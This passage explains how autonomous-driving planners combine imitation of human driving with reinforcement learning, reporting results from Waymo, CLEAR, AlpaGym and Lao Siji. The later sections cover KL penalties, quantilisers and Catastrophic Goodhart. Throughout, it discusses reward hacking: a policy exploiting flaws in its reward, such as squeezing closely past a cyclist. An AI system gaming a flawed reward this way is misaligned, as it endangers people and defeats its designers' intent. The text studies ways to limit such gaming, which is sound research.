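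The imitation loss would teach the planner to copy those crashes, so the researchers tried two ways of weakening that loss. One version of the planner used half the imitation weight for every example. The other used *imitation dropout*, which keeps the full weight for a random half of the examples and sets it to zero for the rest. The researchers then tested each version in 20 variations of several simulated situations.

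When passing a parked car, the planner with dropout collided in 10% of the tests, while every other version collided in about half. The half-weight version did better behind a slow car, where the dropout version twice tried to pass it and grazed the edge of the road. Both versions recovered every time they started out of position on a curve, while the version that only imitated never recovered.

Dropout's advantage with parked cars is hard to explain, because both versions give imitation an average weight of 0.5 and so minimise the same loss on average. The difference must come from how training proceeded or, with only 20 tests, from chance. Dropping the imitation losses doesn't remove all human guidance, because the second group of losses penalises departing from the shape of the recorded path. Bansal and colleagues used the dropout version to drive a real car, though they did not yet consider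 it fully competitive with conventional motion planning.

### Using reward where recordings are scarce

Waymo later added reinforcement learning. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a policy to maximise

$$
J_R(\pi) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big],
$$

where the second term is larger when the policy gives a higher probability to what the human did. Their reward for each step has two parts:

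$$
r = \min(d_{\text{car}} - 1,\, 0) + \mathrm{clip}(-1 - d_{\text{edge}},\, -2,\, 0).
$$

Here $d_{\text{car}}$ is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, and $d_{\text{edge}}$ is the distance to the edge of the road, which is negative while the car is on the road. The clip keeps the second part between −2 and 0. A car 0.4 metres from another vehicle loses 0.6 points, and a car at the edge of the road loses 1. A car parked in a clear space loses nothing, so this reward gives no reason to drive anywhere, and imitation has to supply one.

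The researchers used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. Other road users moved as they had in the recordings. The researchers found the difficult segments with a separate model, which predicted which ones would lead to a collision or near miss if one of Waymo's planners drove them again.

In the most difficult group, the combined method had 38% fewer failures (segments in which the car hits something or leaves the road) than imitation alone. Lu and colleagues report a 40% improvement over reinforcement learning alone. The combined method's failure rate also varied less across the difficulty groups, with a standard deviation of 0.37 compared with 1.29 for behaviour cloning. Training only on the hardest 1% of segments made behaviour cloning much worse, but the combined method still worked well. This supports the researchers' explanation that recordings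 guide the policy in common situations and the reward guides it in rare ones.

The test counts the same events that the reward penalises, so a lower failure rate doesn't show that the driving improved in other ways. But the policy trained only on reward swerved more and accelerated more abruptly, while the combined policy's actions resembled the human drivers'. Even a small weight on reward can help. *IGDrivSim* (2024) reports that a policy that saw less than the human driver was safer when its training gave imitation a weight of 1 and reward a weight of 0.05.

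### What reward does to realism

A policy can avoid crashes by driving in a way no person would. Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop*, measured this in simulated highway traffic, where one model controls nearly all the vehicles. They started from a constraint:

$$
\min_\pi \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P^\pi \,\Vert\, P^E\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{P^\pi}[R(\tau)] \ge 0 .
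$$

$P^\pi$ and $P^E$ are the probabilities of each possible drive for the model and for human drivers, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much they differ. The reward is −1 for each collision or departure from the road and 0 for everything else, so the constraint allows no such events. In practice, the researchers replaced the constraint with a weighted sum in which the reward has a fixed weight. The imitation loss measures the distance between the recorded drive and the one the model produces when it drives by itself.

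The model trained on 465 recordings of 20 seconds each and on 167 staged scenes, such as one in which another car suddenly cuts in. No human drove the staged scenes, so the model learned from them only through the reward.

| Training | Vehicles colliding, recorded scenes | Distance from the human's position after 5 seconds | Vehicles colliding, staged scenes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Closed-loop imitation | 0.89% | 5.0 m | 12.1% |
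| Reward only | 0.23% | 56.9 m | 4.3% |
| Reward plus a bonus for driving near the speed limit | 1.50% | 21.3 m | 7.0% |
| Behaviour cloning plus reward | 3.08% | 47.3 m | 4.5% |
| Closed-loop imitation plus reward | 0.38% | 5.2 m | 3.6% |

Vehicles trained with reward alone had the fewest collisions in recorded scenes but ended up 57 metres from where the human drivers had been. Nearly all of that distance was along the road, because the model had learned to slow down to avoid collisions. The bonus for driving near the speed limit reduced this distance but increased collisions. Vehicles trained with closed-loop imitation plus reward stayed about as close to human driving as those trained with imitation alone, and had less than half as many collisions.

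The method in the fourth row follows Waymo's approach, but its poor result seems to contradict Waymo's. Zhang and colleagues explain that behaviour cloning gives guidance only in states from the recordings, so a vehicle that drifts into other states has only the reward to guide it. Waymo also had far more recordings, so its vehicles probably met fewer unfamiliar states. The comparison is therefore better evidence about combining the two methods with little data than about Waymo's system.

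Training in staged scenes accounted for much of the improvement. When the researchers trained the combined method on recorded scenes only, 9.6% of vehicles collided in staged scenes, compared with 3.6% after training on both kinds of scene. The exact weight on the reward mattered much less. The collision rate stayed between 3.6% and 3.8% with weights of 1, 5 and 10.

### Imitating first and practising afterwards

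Current systems often use the two objectives in turn. A large model learns from recordings, which is relatively cheap, and then practises in a simulator with a reward. *CLEAR*, from Qualcomm, keeps the imitation-trained model frozen during practice and trains a small network to correct its plans. At four fixed distances ahead of the car, the final plan is

$$
y_i = \mathrm{clip}(\hat y_i + \Delta y_i), \qquad v = \mathrm{clip}(\hat v + \Delta v),
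$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the sideways position in the original plan, $\hat v$ is its target speed, and the small network chooses the corrections $\Delta y_i$ and $\Delta v$. The clip keeps each result within a permitted range. The network learns by *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which makes actions more likely if they led to a higher return than expected but limits how much their probabilities change in one update. The reward is Jaeger and colleagues' simple one, based on progress along the route.

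The table compares SimLingo, a model trained only by imitation, with a version of *CLEAR* that uses the same underlying network. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| CARLA test | Imitation only | With corrections learned from reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Routes of 1–2 km: driving score | 13.1 | 37.4 |
| Routes of 1–2 km: success rate | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| Routes of about 150 m: driving score | 85.1 | 85.9 |
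| Routes of about 150 m: success rate | 67.3 | 68.2 |
| Short routes that test giving way | 53.3 | 69.0 |
| Short routes that test emergency braking | 88.3 | 83.4 |
| Short routes that test traffic signs | 82.5 | 67.9 |

The gain on long routes was large, as the theory of compounding error would predict. On short routes the overall score barely changed, because the policy got better at giving way but worse at obeying signs. The reward was also designed to have the same best policy as the benchmark's score, so the policy was trained to maximise something very close to what the test measures.

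Correcting the original plan worked better than learning new pedal and steering outputs, scoring 39.9 rather than 33.9 on the long routes with a newer underlying network. A short period of reinforcement learning can make a policy worse. That network scored 18.4 after imitation alone, 12.7 after reinforcement learning on 10 million samples with small batches, and 39.9 after 100 million samples with large batches. The full run took about six days, with 32 processors running simulators and eight more running the policy.

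NVIDIA's AlpaGym, released in June 2026, lets other developers train in a similar way in the AlpaSim simulator. It supports Alpamayo 1.5, a model with 10 billion parameters, and by default uses group relative policy optimisation, the method that DIAL used with human ratings. NVIDIA suggests starting with a simple reward:

$$
R = 1.0 \times \text{progress} - 10 \times \text{collision} - 5 \times \text{off-road} - 0.01 \times \text{distance from the recorded path}.
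$$

The last term adds a small amount of imitation to the reward. If we ignore that term and progress runs from 0 to 1 over a scene, a policy earns the same reward as a parked car when it completes 9.5 scenes for every one in which it crashes halfway through. That is far too lenient for a real road, although Knox and colleagues' advice to raise crash penalties as the driving improves would apply here too. NVIDIA's guide explains how to run the training, but developers have to measure the results on their own test scenes, so the guide isn't evidence of how much the reward helps.

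### When more human driving doesn't help

*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a limit to what human recordings can add. The researchers started with openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance model, which can keep its lane and follow a vehicle but can't turn at junctions. Their version came third in the 2026 AlpaSim challenge, although they trained only about 5% of its parameters.

Training on human recordings helped a lot at first, raising the score on 433 AlpaSim scenes from 0.377 to 0.766, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then let the policy drive in the simulator while a program with access to the map showed it how to steer back onto its route, much as in DAgger. This raised the score to about 0.91. They also penalised plans that came within 30 centimetres of a road edge or another road user. As in *ChauffeurNet*, the policy could learn from this penalty without a reward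 or trial and error.

Once the policy was learning from its own driving, extra imitation either didn't measurably help or did harm. Copying the human recordings of the training scenes lowered the score by 0.071, and removing a block of extra imitation examples raised it by 0.033. Four other changes, such as using the human's speed as a target, made no clear difference to the score but added between 3 and 18 scenes in which the car caused a collision or left the road. Gao and colleagues give much the same reason as *OPTED*, that a human recording is a poor guide once the policy has left the human's path.

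The policy also didn't control its speed alone. A hand-written rule chose

$$
v^* = \min(v_{\text{set}},\, v_{\text{curve}},\, v_{\text{lead}}),
$$

where $v_{\text{set}}$ comes from the planned speed and the car's speed when it took control, $v_{\text{curve}}$ is the limit for the bend ahead, and $v_{\text{lead}}$ is the limit for following the vehicle in front. Without the last limit, the number of scenes in which the car ran into something ahead rose from 15 to 76. None of the changes to the training data had a similar effect. With its plans passed directly to the simulator's controller, the policy was level with a rival from KE:SAI, so its lead in the full test came from the rule.

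A policy might still be able to learn to brake, since the researchers never trained this one to slow down or tried rewarding it for doing so. They also used the 433 scenes to choose their method, so the scores may be slightly too high. But collecting the practice data and training took only about 36 hours on a single processor, compared with nearly 5,800 processor-hours for *CLEAR*. For a team with little computing power, learning to steer from a teacher and setting speed with a rule may be a better choice than reinforcement learning.

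### How a penalty for leaving the imitator works

*CLEAR*'s practice stage has no imitation loss. PPO limits each change to the policy, but many small changes can still take it far from human driving. A designer can prevent this by penalising differences from the imitator, as DIAL does. The penalty may also limit reward hacking, because people rarely do the strange things that exploit a reward, such as changing lanes endlessly.

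For a single decision, the usual penalty is the *KL divergence*:

$$
D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} .
$$

The penalty is zero when the two policies are identical and large when $\pi$ often chooses actions that $\pi_0$ almost never does. Training maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times this penalty.

To find the best policy, define

$$
\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\, e^{R(a)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_a \pi_0(a)\, e^{R(a)/\beta},
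$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $R(a) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_0(a)} + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this for the reward gives

$$
\sum_a \pi(a) R(a) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0) = \beta \log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi^*).
$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which multiplies the imitator's probability for each action by the exponential of the reward over $\beta$.

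Suppose the imitator stays behind the cyclist 60% of the time, passes with plenty of room 39% of the time, and squeezes past 1% of the time. The designer's reward counts only the time saved, giving 0 points for staying behind, 1 for the wide pass and 2 for the close pass.

| Policy | Follow | Wide pass | Close pass |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Imitator | 60.0% | 39.0% | 1.0% |
| Penalty with $\beta = 1$ | 34.6% | 61.1% | 4.3% |
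| Penalty with $\beta = 0.5$ | 14.9% | 71.5% | 13.6% |
| Penalty with $\beta = 0.25$ | 1.2% | 41.2% | 57.7% |
| Reward only | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With $\beta = 1$, the car passes more often and usually leaves plenty of room. The reward doesn't include clearance, so the tendency to leave room comes from the imitator. But close passes are already four times as common as before, and they become the most common choice once $\beta$ falls below about 0.27.

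The protection also depends on the size of the mistake in the reward. If all rewards lie within a range of width $W$, no action can become more than $e^{W/\beta}$ times as likely as under the imitator. In the example with $\beta = 1$, this limit is about 7.4. If the reward for the close pass were mistakenly 20 instead of 2, the car would squeeze past almost every time.

Some bad behaviour, such as waiting too long, also consists of actions that people often take, so the penalty discourages it much less than a sudden swerve. Suppose the imitator has a 1% chance of pulling away in each tenth of a second while the car is waiting. A policy that never pulls away then has a penalty of only about 0.01 per step, or 1 over ten seconds. A swerve to which the imitator gives a one-in-a-million chance has a penalty of 13.8 in a single step.

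The imitation term in Waymo's 2022 objective limits unusual behaviour even less than a KL penalty does. If a policy copies people 95% of the time and does something they never do in the other 5%, its average log-loss rises by only 0.05. If the imitator assigns that behaviour a one-in-a-million probability, the KL penalty is about 0.49, nearly ten times as large.

A penalty can only keep the policy close to the imitator, which may be a poor copy of human drivers. In their highway experiments, Zhang and colleagues tried replacing their measure of distance from the recorded drives with a KL penalty for departing from a frozen imitator. Collisions in recorded scenes stayed about the same. But after five seconds the vehicles were 15 or 26 metres from where the human driver had been, depending on how the researchers applied the penalty, compared with 5 metres for their own method.

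### Choosing among the better human drives

A *quantiliser* limits unusual behaviour without depending on the size of the reward. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) announced as a framework for error-tolerant software agents. The method ranks the demonstrated actions by the designer's reward, then picks at random from the top share $q$. This is plain imitation when $q = 1$, and as $q$ approaches zero the method comes to pick only the demonstrated action with the highest reward.

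Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives Taylor's bound. If people choose action $a$ with probability $D(a)$, the quantiliser chooses it with probability

$$
Q_q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q} .
$$

With $q = 0.1$, no action can become more than ten times as common. In the cyclist example, the top tenth contains all of the close passes, which are 1% of the total, and enough wide passes to fill the other 9%. The car therefore passes closely 10% of the time, which is worse than under the KL penalty with $\beta = 1$. But the quantiliser would behave the same if the reward for the close pass were 20 or 20,000.

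The bound also limits harm that the designer forgot to include in the reward. If human driving causes an average of $k$ points of such harm, the quantiliser causes at most $k/q$. This guarantee requires demonstrations in which the forgotten harm is small on average, and Carey shows that it disappears if the reward can also leave out unlimited benefits. An algorithm that picks the action with the highest weighted sum of imitation and reward has no such guarantee when actions are continuous, as in steering.

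In driving, the quantiliser would have to choose among whole drives. If it chose separately at each step, the limits on how much more likely it can make each action would multiply. With $q = 0.5$, a particular sequence of 20 actions could become about a million times as likely as in human driving. Choosing among whole drives avoids this, but nobody has recordings of a thousand people driving through exactly the same traffic.

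Carey tested quantilisers on three simple control tasks and games with deliberately flawed rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the flaw in all three, and the quantilisers scored higher on the true reward. A quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ also clearly beat plain imitation at making a simulated robot hop, but the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. One of those was a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilisers learned from a limited number of demonstrations, so they only approximated the one in the proof.

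### When rare errors in the reward are very large

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail even when it keeps the policy extremely close to the imitator. This can happen when the reward's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose the imitator's drives have a chance of $1/t^2$ of receiving a mistaken bonus larger than $t$. If a policy raised the chance of a bonus above 100 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, its average reward would rise by about 2 points, with a KL divergence from the imitator of only 0.036. If it instead raised the chance of a bonus above 10,000 from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10,000, its average reward would rise by about the same amount, with a divergence of only 0.0008. A policy can therefore get arbitrarily high reward for almost no penalty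 by favoring ever larger and rarer errors.

If the chance of an erroneous bonus above $t$ falls exponentially, as $e^{-t}$, exploiting rarer errors doesn't reduce the divergence needed for the same gain in reward. Raising the chance of a bonus above 100 to 1 in 100 adds about 1 point of reward and a divergence of 0.94. Raising the chance of a bonus above 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 also adds about 1 point, with a divergence of about 1.

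The formula for $\pi^*$ also fails when rewards are heavy-tailed. $Z$ is the imitator's average of $e^{R/\beta}$, which is then infinite for every value of $\beta$, so no best policy exists. In the cases Kwa and colleagues describe, the measured reward grows without limit while the true quality ends up no better than the imitator's. Picking only the highest-reward drives has the same problem if errors in the measured reward are independent of true quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail.

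More encouragingly, they proved that weakening the penalty makes true quality rise without limit if true quality has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. They doubt that this independence holds in practice. It clearly doesn't in the cyclist example, because squeezing past saves time by giving up clearance, which the reward ignores.

It is unclear how often the heavy-tailed failure would happen in driving. The theorem shows that bad policies with a small penalty exist, but Kwa and colleagues point out that training may not find them. Their version of the theorem for sequences of decisions also assumes that each action has a predictable result, which is more realistic for a program writing text than for a car in traffic. When they examined two reward models used with language models, the rewards looked mostly light-tailed.

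A bounded reward rules out this failure. Waymo's 2022 reward is between −3 and 0 at each step, and the PDM score is between 0 and 1. But a bounded reward can still be wrong by enough to change how the car drives. In the cyclist example, the rewards differed by only 2 points, and with $\beta = 0.25$ the car squeezed past more than half the time.
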